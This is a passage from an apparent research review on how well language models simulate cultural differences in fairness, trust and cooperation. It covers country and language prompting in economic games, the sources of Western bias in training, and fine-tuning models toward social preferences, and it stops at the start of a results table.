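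GPT-4o reproduced the most country findings but was the worst at predicting which individuals within a country are trusting. GPT-4o-mini in local languages did well on individuals but reproduced only one country finding. A good result on one test is therefore weak evidence of a good result on the other. Newer models weren't reliably better, since Gemini 2.5 Flash reproduced fewer country findings than Gemini 2.0 Flash.

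The match between individuals was slightly better in richer countries. If one country's income per person is fifty times another's, its correlation would be about 0.03 higher. Population and the number of internet users made no clear difference, which is surprising if models learn best about the countries whose people write the most.

The English run of GPT-4o-mini is harder to interpret. The share of countries with a positive correlation was higher in English than in the local languages for negative reciprocity (99 percent versus 88 percent) and lower for trust (37 percent versus 84 percent). But the researchers collected the two sets of answers nearly nine months apart, and a programming error in the earlier set made the software repeat any question the model answered with 0, on a scale from 0 to 10, until it gave another number. Language may explain some of the difference, but this comparison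 can't show how much.

### How much do simulated people disagree?

The models also failed to reproduce the variety of human answers. For each country, the researchers counted the different scores in the real and simulated data. The simulated data had about a tenth as many different scores for altruism and a seventh as many for negative reciprocity.

These ratios exaggerate the problem somewhat. Both measures combine several questions, and the original survey filled in missing answers with estimates, which adds to the number of distinct human scores. The trust measure doesn't have this issue because it is a single question with eleven possible answers. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had the widest range on that question, used only about seven of the eleven answers in a typical country.

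The models' answers varied slightly more when they simulated people from poorer countries, although one might expect less variation for unfamiliar populations. But variation is only useful if it reflects how real individuals differ, and the simulated answers matched those of individuals less well within poorer countries.

### Agents from six small-scale societies

A country's name is a very short instruction, so a longer description might work better. González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, gave a model detailed profiles of the Hadza, the Machiguenga, the Tsimane, the Orma, the Aché of Paraguay and the Yanomami of Venezuela and Brazil. They call the results synthetic cultural agents, and built each one as follows:

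1. A program searches Google for what characterises the group and downloads the top results.
2. It cuts the text into passages of about 2,000 words and picks out the ten most relevant.
3. A language model uses these passages to write a profile of the group's way of life, kinship, economy, politics and values.
4. GPT-3.5 receives the profile, with an instruction to answer as a representative member of the group.

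The sources for the Hadza profile included Wikipedia, National Geographic and a blog post that calls the Hadza lifestyle depression-proof. González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge that WEIRD people write most such texts, so the profiles describe these societies as outsiders see them.

Each agent had $10 to divide, an amount described as a day's wage. It answered yes or no to each of eleven possible splits, from giving nothing to giving everything, and did this 100 times. The repetitions measure how much one agent's answers vary by chance, not how much a hundred villagers would disagree.

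In the dictator game, the agents for all six groups together agreed to only 178 of 6,600 proposed gifts, and the Yanomami agent agreed to 4 of 1,100. Field experiments allow a comparison with real people for three of the groups. Half is the most common gift among real Tsimane and Orma, but the Tsimane agent agreed to give half only 3 times in 100 and the Orma agent 4 times in 100, and both agents agreed more often to give nothing.

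González Bonorino and colleagues conclude that none of the agents is purely selfish, because all of them usually refused to give nothing. But every agent refused an even split more often than that, so the refusals are not evidence of generosity. The player in a real dictator game also has to choose a division, and an agent that refuses all eleven hasn't chosen one. The prompt stated that an experimenter "proposes that you give at most" a certain sum, and the agents may have refused because this wording made the experimenter seem to be interfering.

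The ultimatum game worked better, and five of the groups have real results to compare with. In the table, low offers are between 10 and 30 percent.

| Society | Offer the agent agreed to make most often, % | Low offers the agent rejected, % | What real people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga | 60 | 54 | rejected one offer |
| Tsimane | 60 and 70 | 68 | rejected none |
| Orma | 60 | 72 | rejected 4% of all offers |
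| Aché | 60 | 73 | rejected none |
| Hadza | 60 | 77 | rejected 24% of all offers |
| Yanomami | 50 and 60 | 91 | no experiment |

Among the five groups with real data, the Hadza reject the most offers, and the Hadza agent also rejected the most. Its lead over the Machiguenga agent was statistically significant, but its lead over the Orma, Aché and Tsimane agents could be due to chance.

The levels are much further from reality. The Tsimane agent rejected even splits 41 percent of the time, although real Tsimane rejected no offers. The Machiguenga agent was most willing to offer 60 percent, though real Machiguenga offered 26 percent on average. González Bonorino and colleagues also seem to have used a wrong benchmark for the Orma. They give 30 percent as the most common offer, but Henrich and colleagues found that it was 50 percent.

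González Bonorino and colleagues suggest that the high rejection rates may reflect recent changes in these societies, since markets have spread and the profiles draw on current web pages. A simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5 kept much of its default behavior. Without any profile, it rejected almost every offer of half or less. The profiles made it more accepting, but still far less accepting than most of the real groups.

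### Could the agents have been repeating published results?

Most of the field experiments appeared years before GPT-3.5's training ended, so its training data probably included accounts of them. A web search for a group might also turn up that group's results. In the later version of the paper, *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino and colleagues concede that their work fails a standard proposed by Jens Ludwig and co-authors, which requires that a model's training data not include the results used to check it. They argue that even "regurgitation" would be useful if it made the agents more representative.

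Recall of the published results can't explain most of what the agents did, because their behaviour doesn't match those results. An agent that had memorised the Tsimane findings would accept low offers. Leakage of the results into the training data is mainly a problem for interpreting the successes, such as the Hadza agent's high rate of rejection. The model could have learned from that data that the Hadza reject low offers, rather than inferring it from the way they live.

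For a clean test, researchers would profile a society that has never played these games and record the agent's answers before running the experiment with people. González Bonorino and colleagues recommend this. Their Yanomami agent predicted tiny gifts and very frequent rejection, but they knew of no experiment with real Yanomami to check these predictions against.

### Predicting gifts in twelve countries

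A model might know a country's norms without acting on them. In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024) tested whether GPT-4 had this knowledge. They collected the instructions for 108 versions of the dictator game that people had played in 12 countries. They gave GPT-4 each set of instructions and asked it to imagine 1,000 people living in the country where that version was played and estimate how many would make each choice.

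In the 94 standard games, people gave away 30.6 percent on average, and GPT-4 predicted 42.4 percent. It expected too much generosity in 74 of the 94. For 41 of them, Capraro and colleagues could also compare the full distributions:

| Choice | Real people, % | GPT-4's prediction, % |
|---|---|---|
| Give nothing | 34.7 | 22.3 |
| Give half | 25.9 | 15.7 |
| Give everything | 8.5 | 21.6 |

GPT-4 correctly predicted that the amounts given would cluster at nothing, half and everything, but it greatly overestimated the share of people who give everything. In some other versions, where the dictator could also take money from the recipient, people took 17 percent on average, but GPT-4 predicted that they would give 18 percent.

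This benchmark is a better test of whether GPT-4 was recalling published results. Its training data ended in 2021, so the data could have included the older studies but not the newer ones. If GPT-4 had memorised results, its predictions should be more accurate for the older studies, but Capraro and colleagues found no significant difference. Its predictions were also no more accurate for English-speaking countries. The version published in 2025 added GPT-4o, whose predictions were similarly optimistic.

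These results reflect how GPT-4 expects people in general to behave more than what it knows about particular countries. Capraro and colleagues report how far off GPT-4's predictions were, but not whether it ranked the twelve countries correctly. A model that predicted 42 percent for every country would have nearly the same average error as GPT-4.

### Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and the United States

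*Beyond WEIRD* (2025) compared GPT-4's simulated respondents with real people in two Gulf states and the United States. The questions covered sustainability, financial literacy and women's participation in the labour force, so the results are weak evidence about fairness or punishment. The simulated averages were reasonably close to the real ones in all three countries, but real and simulated answers correlated less well across the full set of questions in the Gulf states than in the United States.

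In all three countries, the simulated people were more progressive and financially literate than the real ones. The exaggeration was smaller in the Gulf, where a Western default that the country label had failed to remove would be expected to make it greatest. GPT-4 may have partly adjusted for local attitudes, or it may portray people too favorably in general, as it does when it predicts their gifts.

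### Measured traits instead of a nationality

Another approach describes how an individual behaves and puts less emphasis on nationality. In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) used data from a paid survey of 1,000 Americans. The survey measured 21 traits, including altruism, trust, dislike of having less than others, and willingness to punish both selfish and generous people. The researchers gave each simulated person one respondent's scores, age, gender and country. The simulated people then played the ultimatum game with 100 coins.

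Without these descriptions, GPT-4o usually offered about 40 coins and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 50, while Gemini 2.5 Pro offered 40 almost every time. As responders, all three accepted nearly any offer above 20. The descriptions made the models more likely to reject unfair offers and brought them closer to human responders. Kitadai and colleagues measured this closeness with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one set of answers would have to shift to match the other. In the table, smaller numbers mean a closer match with people, and all values are in hundredths.

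| Model | Role | No traits | 6 traits | 21 traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | proposer | 1.13 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | responder | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | proposer | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | responder | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | proposer | 1.49 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | responder | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Responders improved much more than proposers in relative terms, partly because their decisions are easier to infer from the traits. If the prompt describes someone who strongly dislikes having less than others and readily punishes selfishness, a model can easily infer that this person would reject a low offer. A proposer has to guess how a stranger will react, and the proposer's own trait scores help less with that. Gemini did best with six traits rather than the longer list. Kitadai and colleagues think it may have taken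 the longer list too literally and rejected too many offers.

The traits and the ultimatum offers came from different groups of people, so the study can only compare overall distributions, not individuals. It also covers a single country. Using the method for Kenya or Japan would require measuring the same traits in a sample from that country, and researchers who had done that would already know much of what they wanted to learn from the model. The method could still be useful for an agent that has to act for a population whose preferences someone has measured.

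### Knowledge, stereotype and action

A model's response to a country label reflects real knowledge of that country's norm if its average answer moves in the right direction by about the right amount and its answers still vary widely. The movement should usually be small. Falk and colleagues estimate that nationality accounts for 12 percent of the variation in altruism. If the standard deviation among all people is 1, the standard deviation of national averages is √0.12, or about 0.35, and the standard deviation among people within a country is √0.88, or about 0.94. A model that gives the same answer for every Egyptian is therefore wrong about Egyptians, even if that answer matches their average.

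Stereotypes can get the direction of a difference right but exaggerate its size. In countries with stronger family ties, real people are somewhat more altruistic, with a correlation of 0.27. Six of the eight simulated surveys reproduced this link, but with correlations between 0.37 and 0.57. The simulations also exaggerated the gender gap in altruism. Real women score 0.10 higher than men, but the gap was 0.42 with GPT-4o and 0.45 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. When a stereotype gets the direction wrong, as with skilled people and trust, a more detailed prompt can make the simulation worse.

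*Simulating human well-being with large language models* supports this reading. It covered 64,000 people in 64 countries and found the largest errors in countries with little presence in the models' training data. An experiment in the study suggested that the models relied on superficial associations between words, which caused errors in unfamiliar settings. Most texts link "income" and "health" with happiness, so such associations give plausible answers in many countries. Norms of punishment vary more, and fewer words are obviously associated with them.

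The way models play can also differ from the way they predict people will play. GPT-4 predicted that only about 16 percent of people would give exactly half in the dictator game, yet most of the leading models of 2024 gave exactly half when they were the dictator. Those models weren't playing as citizens of a named country, so the contrast doesn't show whether a model told to do so would play the way it predicts that country's people will. To test that, researchers would have to ask one model to predict how the country's people play, have the same model play as one of them, and compare both with real results, and none of these studies did all three.

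## Does the language of the prompt change how a model cooperates?

Changing the language of a prompt often changes how much a model cooperates, sometimes by more than 30 percentage points. But the same language can make one model more cooperative and another less so. No published study shows that these changes match differences between the people who speak the languages.

### What would count as a cultural effect?

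The language of a prompt might affect how a model cooperates because training text in different languages reflects different cultures. Most Vietnamese text, for example, comes from Vietnamese people, so it reflects what they consider fair and whom they trust. A model trained on this text may continue a Vietnamese prompt somewhat as a Vietnamese writer would. If so, translating a game into Vietnamese should bring out Vietnamese cooperation norms, even when the prompt names no country.

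A model could also play differently in two languages for reasons that have nothing to do with culture:

- The translation may change the task. Even in English, changing the order of the options in a survey can shift a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.
- The model may be weaker in one of the languages and make more mistakes about the payoffs.
- The difference may be due to chance, especially if researchers run each game only a few times.

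A difference in how a model cooperates across prompt languages is good evidence of a cultural effect only if it matches a measured difference between speakers of those languages, preferably in the same game. It should also appear in several models and in more than one translation of the prompt.

People who share a language don't always share norms, so it is hard to find a human difference that a model's responses in two languages should match. In Herrmann and colleagues' public goods game without punishment, students in Riyadh contributed more than those in Melbourne but less than those in Boston, so the results give no clear prediction for English and Arabic prompts. With punishment, students in all three English-speaking cities contributed far more than those in the two Arabic-speaking ones. That version would be a much better test, but no study comparing prompt languages seems to have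 used it.

### The prisoner's dilemma in five languages

The largest study of prompt language and cooperation uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In this version, each player tries to keep their own penalty low. The penalty is 2 each if both cooperate and 6 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets 10. Defecting lowers a player's own penalty whatever the other player does, but both players are worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

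In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model play ten rounds of this game. They used five models and five languages, and multiplied all the penalties by one of ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000. They also told each agent either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". With four persona pairings and ten repetitions of each game, this made 10,000 pairs of agents. They assembled the data in August and September 2026.

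The table shows how often each model cooperated in each language, averaged over personas and payoff scales.

| Model | English, % | French, % | Vietnamese, % | Chinese, % | Arabic, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 43 | 24 | 57 | 42 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80 | 66 | 57 | 55 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 71 | 73 | 76 | 71 | 84 |
| Qwen3 235B | 46 | 37 | 47 | 46 | 42 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 80 | 84 | 60 | 59 |

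Claude cooperated least in Vietnamese, the language in which Grok cooperated most. Arabic produced the lowest cooperation rates in GPT and Grok but the highest in Gemini. If the models had all absorbed Arabic speakers' norms from Arabic text, prompts in Arabic should at least have shifted their cooperation rates in the same direction.

Han and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in cooperation came from each factor. An effect differs by model if it raises cooperation in some models and lowers it in others, or changes it much more in some than in others.

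| Source of variation | Share, % |
|---|---|
| Which model played | 45.4 |
| Payoff scale, differing by model | 17.9 |
| Language, differing by model | 17.0 |
| Payoff scale, shared by all models | 5.8 |
| Combination of language and payoff scale | 3.6 |
| Language, shared by all models | 1.5 |
| Remainder | 8.7 |

The language of the prompt clearly affects how much a model cooperates, but only 1.5 percent of the variation comes from an effect shared across models, as the cultural hypothesis predicts. Averaged over the five models, cooperation ranged from 55 percent in Arabic to 62 percent in English.

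Grok, playing in English, cooperated 14 percent of the time at the smallest payoff scale and 100 percent at two of the larger ones. The scale should not have mattered, because multiplying every penalty by 100 doesn't change which choice is better. People also respond to stakes, but usually only modestly.

The scale of the penalties can reverse a comparison between languages. With penalties of up to 0.1, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated 45 percent of the time in English and 75 percent in French. With penalties of up to 10, it cooperated 86 percent of the time in English and 55 percent in French. Each figure comes from 40 pairs of agents, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A researcher who had tried only one scale could have wrongly generalized about which language makes the model more cooperative.

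The table of variation omits personas because each cooperation rate averages over them, but personas often had a larger effect than language. Qwen3 cooperated 7 percent of the time when told it was cooperative and 80 percent when told it was selfish. Grok also cooperated more when told it was selfish, though the difference was smaller. Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told they were cooperative at most scales, with differences of 21 and 22 points, but did the opposite when no penalty in the prompt was larger than 1.

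A likely reason for the reversal in Qwen3 and Grok is that the prompt presents the game as a criminal interrogation, where "cooperative" could mean loyal to one's partner or helpful to the police. Translations of the word may suggest one meaning more strongly than the other, which would change how much a model cooperates in a language for reasons unrelated to its speakers' norms.

The Arabic and Chinese prompts also have a flaw that Han and colleagues kept from an earlier set of templates. These prompts list the numbers as penalties but tell the agent to maximise its reward. An agent that read the numbers as rewards would always choose the cooperative option, which has the larger number whatever the other player does (10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0). The flaw could therefore inflate cooperation in these two languages. It can't explain the whole pattern, since GPT and Grok cooperated least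 in Arabic.

It is also doubtful how far these rates reflect a norm of cooperation. A player who follows such a norm usually pays attention to what the partner does, but all five models relied more on their own previous move than on their partner's. Qwen3 was less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated.

Han and colleagues conclude that their design cannot identify a cultural mechanism. They had only one translation per language and no comparison with human speakers, and the models moved in different directions.

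### Public goods in English and Vietnamese

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, makes more confident claims about culture. Groups of three agents played a ten-round public goods game in English and Vietnamese. In each round, each agent paid either 10 or nothing into a pot. If the pot is doubled and split equally, three contributors gain 10 each, but a lone contributor loses about 3.

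The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. Agents with a selfish persona hardly ever contributed in either language. Agents with a cooperative persona contributed more in English, by up to 29 percentage points. The gap was widest in GPT-4o, while Mistral contributed almost equally in both languages. Each model's curves average only six to ten runs.

Huynh and colleagues suggest that English prompts may evoke ideas of fairness and reciprocity, while Vietnamese prompts may evoke a more cautious or payoff-maximising approach. But their paper contradicts itself when comparing strategies in the prisoner's dilemma across five languages. Constant defection was most common in Arabic, followed by Vietnamese, according to the main text, but most common in English according to the appendix. The appendix also reports that Vietnamese prompts produced the most unconditional cooperation,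 which the researchers attribute to collectivist norms.

A cultural explanation is weak if it can account for either result. To know which result culture would produce, we would need data on how Vietnamese and English speakers play the same games, which Huynh and colleagues acknowledge they don't have.

### Does it help if the agents can talk?

Letting agents message each other could strengthen a cultural effect, because they would then write in the prompt's language as well as read it. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues tested this in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (July 2025), using GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in English, Arabic and Vietnamese. Native speakers corrected the machine translations, so crude translation errors are less likely to explain the results than in most of these studies.

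In the prisoner's dilemma, being able to exchange one message before each round made Llama more cooperative in Arabic and in most of the English games, but less cooperative in Vietnamese. Llama still had lower average penalties in Vietnamese than in the other two languages. GPT-4o became slightly less cooperative with messages in all three languages.

Llama's pattern changed in the battle of the sexes, a game in which both players gain by choosing the same option but each prefers a different one. Messages helped Llama or made no difference in Vietnamese, but often did slight harm in English and Arabic. The results for this game were unstable, with wide margins of error.

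If Llama had learned from Vietnamese text that talk is a good or poor basis for cooperation, messages should have had a similar effect in both games. The effect of Vietnamese itself also differed between studies, with Llama 4 Maverick cooperating more in it and GPT-4o less. Buscemi and colleagues compared the models with each other and with game theory, but not with Arabic, English or Vietnamese speakers.

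In the repeated games, both models wrote their longest messages in Vietnamese and their shortest in Arabic. This may reflect how the languages are written rather than how much people negotiate, since Vietnamese usually needs more characters to say the same thing and written Arabic omits most short vowels.

### Bargaining in Hindi, Gujarati and Punjabi

In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) left the rules in English and changed only the language in which the agents bargained. They tested four older models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the Hindi, Gujarati and Punjabi games, the prompt included the line "You speak and bargain only in", followed by the name of the language. The English games had no such line. Each game paired two different models.

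The table shows the results for an ultimatum game over 100 units, in which the agents could bargain for several turns.

| Language | Average first offer | Acceptance, % |
|---|---|---|
| English | 43.3 | 93.1 |
| Hindi | 45.1 | 88.3 |
| Gujarati | 43.2 | 84.4 |
| Punjabi | 38.0 | 86.7 |

The lower offers in Punjabi and the lower acceptance rates in Gujarati and Punjabi were statistically significant. Sinha and colleagues then repeated the game with two rewordings of the language instruction and a version written in the language itself. Offers in Punjabi were the lowest in every version. This is better evidence than most that a difference doesn't depend on the wording of a single prompt.

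The agents were not generally more reluctant to agree in the Indian languages. When they haggled over a price, they reached a deal in at least 98.8 percent of games in those languages, compared with 97.1 percent in English. They also exchanged more resources in the Indian languages, about 19 units compared with 16 in English, and the gains were just as evenly balanced.

These results do not show that Punjabi speakers make lower offers than Hindi speakers, since Sinha and colleagues present no human results for any of the languages. They also pool the model pairs, so a single model could be responsible for much of the difference. Telling an agent that it speaks only Punjabi also gives it an identity, so the effect may come partly from that label, as in country prompting.

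### A fishing lake in Japanese

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) expected models to cooperate more in Japanese because Japanese culture emphasises group harmony. They tested this in GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish in a shared lake for up to twelve months. The lake starts with 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to a limit of 100 tons. Each agent can therefore take 10 tons a month indefinitely, or 120 tons over the whole simulation.

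| Model | Months survived, English | Months survived, Japanese | Catch per agent, English | Catch per agent, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 | 119 | 86 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 11 | 71 | 87 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

Curvo and colleagues report no significant difference between the languages, contrary to their hypothesis. That is a fair summary of the survival results, although a model that already lasts all twelve months in English cannot improve. The catches changed more. In Japanese, DeepSeek-V3 left many more fish in the lake than it needed to, while GPT-4o came closer to the sustainable limit. In GPT-4o-mini's only month, the agents took equal shares in English and very unequal ones in Japanese, which does not suggest group harmony.

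The researchers doubt their translation. They used DeepL, a machine translation service, and a non-native Japanese speaker checked only part of the result. They also note that the models may have seen little Japanese text, so a model trained mainly on Japanese would be a better test.

The prediction also had a weakness, because it relied on a general description of Japanese culture rather than on how Japanese people behave in such a game.

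### Comparisons with real respondents

Some studies compare prompt languages with human data, but they measure opinions instead of cooperation. Kwok, Bravansky and Griffin (2024), in *Evaluating Cultural Adaptability of a Large Language Model*, had GPT-3.5 simulate the reactions of 7,286 people in 15 countries to persuasive news articles. Naming a person's country brought the simulated reactions closer to the real ones. Prompting in the person's native language made the match significantly worse, especially in some languages. The match should have improved if prompting in a language made the model express its speakers' views.

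Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Agent-Based World Modeling for Social Science*, found some evidence in the other direction. They gave simulated people the age, religion, occupation and other traits of real survey respondents, then compared the simulated answers to opinion questions with the distribution of real answers in each country. The native language gave a better match than English in 13 of 21 countries. If each language were equally likely to give the better match, the native language would still come out ahead in at least 13 countries about one time in five, so the count alone is weak evidence.

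The size of the differences is more persuasive. Prompting in the local language helped most for languages with relatively little training text, most of them not written in the Latin alphabet, while English was better only by small margins, mainly in Spanish-speaking countries. This goes against the idea that models do worse in languages they know less well. Zhang and colleagues used newer models than GPT-3.5, mostly GPT-4o-mini, which may explain part of the disagreement with Kwok and colleagues. But GPT-4o-mini showed no consistent advantage for local languages in the simulated Global Preference Survey, where English did better on negative reciprocity and worse on trust.

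Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Lu, Song and Zhang, which found differences in cognitive style and social orientation between responses to Chinese and English prompts. Cognitive style concerns habits of thought, such as whether one pairs hair with beard or with shampoo. Social orientation, or whether people see themselves mainly as individuals or as members of a group, is closer to cooperation, but it doesn't measure how someone divides money, whom they punish or how far they trust a stranger. In the prisoner's dilemma of Han and colleagues, Claude cooperated more in Chinese than in English and GPT cooperated less, so a general shift toward the group in Chinese would not predict how either model plays.

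## Where does the skew come from, and can training shift it?

The Western lean probably comes from both the text models learn from and the later training that turns them into assistants, though the clearest before-and-after evidence is for the later training. Further training can change how a model answers surveys or plays games, sometimes with only a few hundred examples. But the change often doesn't carry over to a new game, and researchers have mostly trained models on survey answers or economic theory rather than on how people in particular societies share, trust and punish.

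### The text models learn from

Most training text is in English, so American habits could become a model's default without anyone choosing them. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) traces one such habit, American English, from the training data through models' internal representations to their output. When asked for English without a specified variety, most models write American English. Asking for British English reduces the American usage but often doesn't remove it.

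Spelling and vocabulary are very different from fairness, and norms are harder to count in web pages than spellings are. The word-grouping test in *Which Humans?* is closer to culture, and deliberate tuning is unlikely to explain GPT's Western answers. But the test used a finished model, so it can't rule out an accidental effect of later training.

### What changes when a model becomes an assistant?

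A model that has only been through pretraining is called a base model. Developers usually turn it into an assistant with supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate example answers to users' requests, followed by preference tuning. When developers release the intermediate versions, researchers can test each one to see at which stage a bias appears.

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) did this with nine versions of two small models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. It used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered, and measured how closely each model's probabilities for the options matched the percentages of people who chose them in each country. The table shows how much more closely Llama 2 matched the answers of Americans than those of people in three other countries. A negative number means it matched the Americans'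 answers less closely.

| Compared with | Base model, % | Chat model, % |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

Every model they tested was closer to Nigerians than to Americans before this training and closer to Americans afterwards. The models' agreement with Germans and Australians relative to Americans didn't change significantly.

The shifts are small, and the base models may have been less balanced than they look. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the options, because it hasn't learned to answer questions, will fit most countries about equally well. Once it gives definite answers, a skew it had already learned from its training text could become visible. The survey questions covered topics such as politics, media and religion, so the results are weak evidence about sharing or punishment.

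### Who rates the answers?

If raters come mostly from one society, preference tuning could teach a model that society's norms. According to Ryan and colleagues, OpenAI reported in 2022 that the people who rated answers for one of its early assistants were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. Since then, most developers of human-written preference data haven't published such details.

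Ryan and colleagues also examined the reward model for Starling, a chat model built on Mistral 7B. A reward model predicts how highly raters would score an answer, so developers can use it to train a chat model without asking a person about every reply. The researchers gave it 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag, with the names of 181 countries as answers. Its ranking of the countries correlated at 0.93 with how favourably American adults rated them in a 2017 Gallup poll.

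Starling's own ranking of countries stayed close to that of the Mistral base model and had little in common with the reward model's. Ryan and colleagues conclude that preference tuning has little influence on topics it doesn't cover, and that on those topics the model keeps what it learned in pretraining. Users rarely ask an assistant whether to fine a generous stranger, so by this reasoning a model's habits of punishment may come mainly from pretraining, even if its opinions on often-discussed topics come from tuning.

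Raters can still matter when their judgements cover the topic in question. *Do Large Language Models Know Folktales?* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Jinnai that models learn a community's everyday morality more accurately from ratings by its own members. It also cites work showing that simple forms of preference tuning can let the majority's preferences override a minority's. Recruiting a few raters from each country would therefore not be enough if training averaged their ratings.

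### Why do models keep choosing Japan?

A more recent comparison of base and tuned models found a lean toward two countries, only one of them Western. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked eight assistants 1,320 questions in each of 24 languages. A typical question required the assistant to choose a place and say what values shape family life there. The assistants included GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2.

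Most answers were about a country where the language of the question is official. Among the other countries, five of the models named Japan most often and two named the United States, while Gemini named both equally often. Models named a wider range of countries when asked in languages with more text in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages (rank correlation 0.84).

To find out when the concentration appears, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues tested OLMo models, whose developer releases a version after each training stage. The table shows how evenly the models spread their answers over countries when asked in English. A score of 1 would mean they named countries equally often.

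| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After all tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Most of the change happened during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference tuning. If this is also true for norms, the people or programs that write the example answers may matter more than the raters. Seven of eight other models, from four developers, also spread their answers less evenly after tuning. The eighth, Gemma 2 9B, barely changed.

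But this study measures which country a model chooses to write about, not whose norms it follows. A model that picks Japan for a question about festivals may still divide money as an American would. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), Luther and Brown tested eight models on a survey of cultural values, and most models' default answers were closest to those of the United States. The models had trouble answering like Japanese people even when told to, so a tendency to choose Japan as a topic doesn't seem to come with Japanese values.

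### Do models learn the skew from each other?

Developers often use one model's output to train another. GPT-4 supplied the training ratings for three of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied, and some of the example answers came from users' conversations with ChatGPT. A cultural skew in OpenAI's models could therefore have spread to other developers' models without any contribution from those developers' own staff or raters.

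This would help explain why Chinese-made models often answer like Americans, although shared web text could explain it too. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) found that five open-weight models were close together on the cultural map when the prompt named no country, which fits either explanation. But the twelve models of Nguyen and Ahmad were widely scattered on the same kind of map, and *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese models favour harmony where Western ones favour autonomy.

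To separate the causes, researchers would have to change one of them at a time. They could train copies of the same base model, one on example answers from Americans, one on answers from Kenyans and one on answers from GPT-4, keeping the requests and the amount of data the same. Ryan and colleagues used models that other developers had already released, which differ in several ways, so they acknowledge that they couldn't test individual changes.

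### Training a model toward a social preference

Whatever the source of a default, further training may be able to replace it. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained two versions of GPT-4o, one to be self-interested and one to be moral in a sense taken from the philosopher Immanuel Kant. Their procedure shows how little data such training needs:

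1. They wrote down a formula for what each agent wants. The self-interested agent maximises its own expected payoff. The moral agent gives half the weight to its own expected payoff and half to the payoff it would get if the other player followed the same strategy.
2. They generated versions of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds, with different payoffs each time.
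3. They calculated each agent's best strategy, assuming that the other player cooperates as often as people did in an earlier experiment. That was 33 percent of the time when moving first, 28 percent after the first player had cooperated and 11 percent after the first player had defected.
4. They wrote out each game as a conversation, in which the model receives the rules and replies with the calculation and the answer.
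5. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 400 of these conversations for each agent, so that it learned to produce similar replies.

In one of their games, both players get 81 if they cooperate and 38 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 34. A self-interested player who moves second always defects, because defecting pays 90 instead of 81 if the first player cooperated and 38 instead of 34 if the first player defected. The same player cooperates when moving first if they expect the second player to cooperate with probability 0.28 after cooperation and 0.11 after defection. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2, compared with 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7 for defecting.

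The moral agent would reject this plan. Averaged over the two roles, the plan earns 51.2 against people and 62 against a copy of itself, for a score of 56.6. Cooperating first and also returning the other player's cooperation earns slightly less against people, 49.7, but 81 against a copy, for a score of 65.3.

In most of the 400 games, the agent's best strategy differed from that of other types, such as an altruist or someone who dislikes inequality. Otherwise the model could have learned the right moves for the wrong reason.

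Lu and colleagues then tested both agents on this game and on simplified trust and ultimatum games, which were not in the training data. In the trust game, the first player either invests or doesn't, and the second returns a fixed share or keeps everything. In the ultimatum game, the first player proposes an equal or an unequal split. The table shows how often each player made each choice. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with 112 people.

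| Choice | People, % | GPT-4o, % | Self-interested, % | Moral, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
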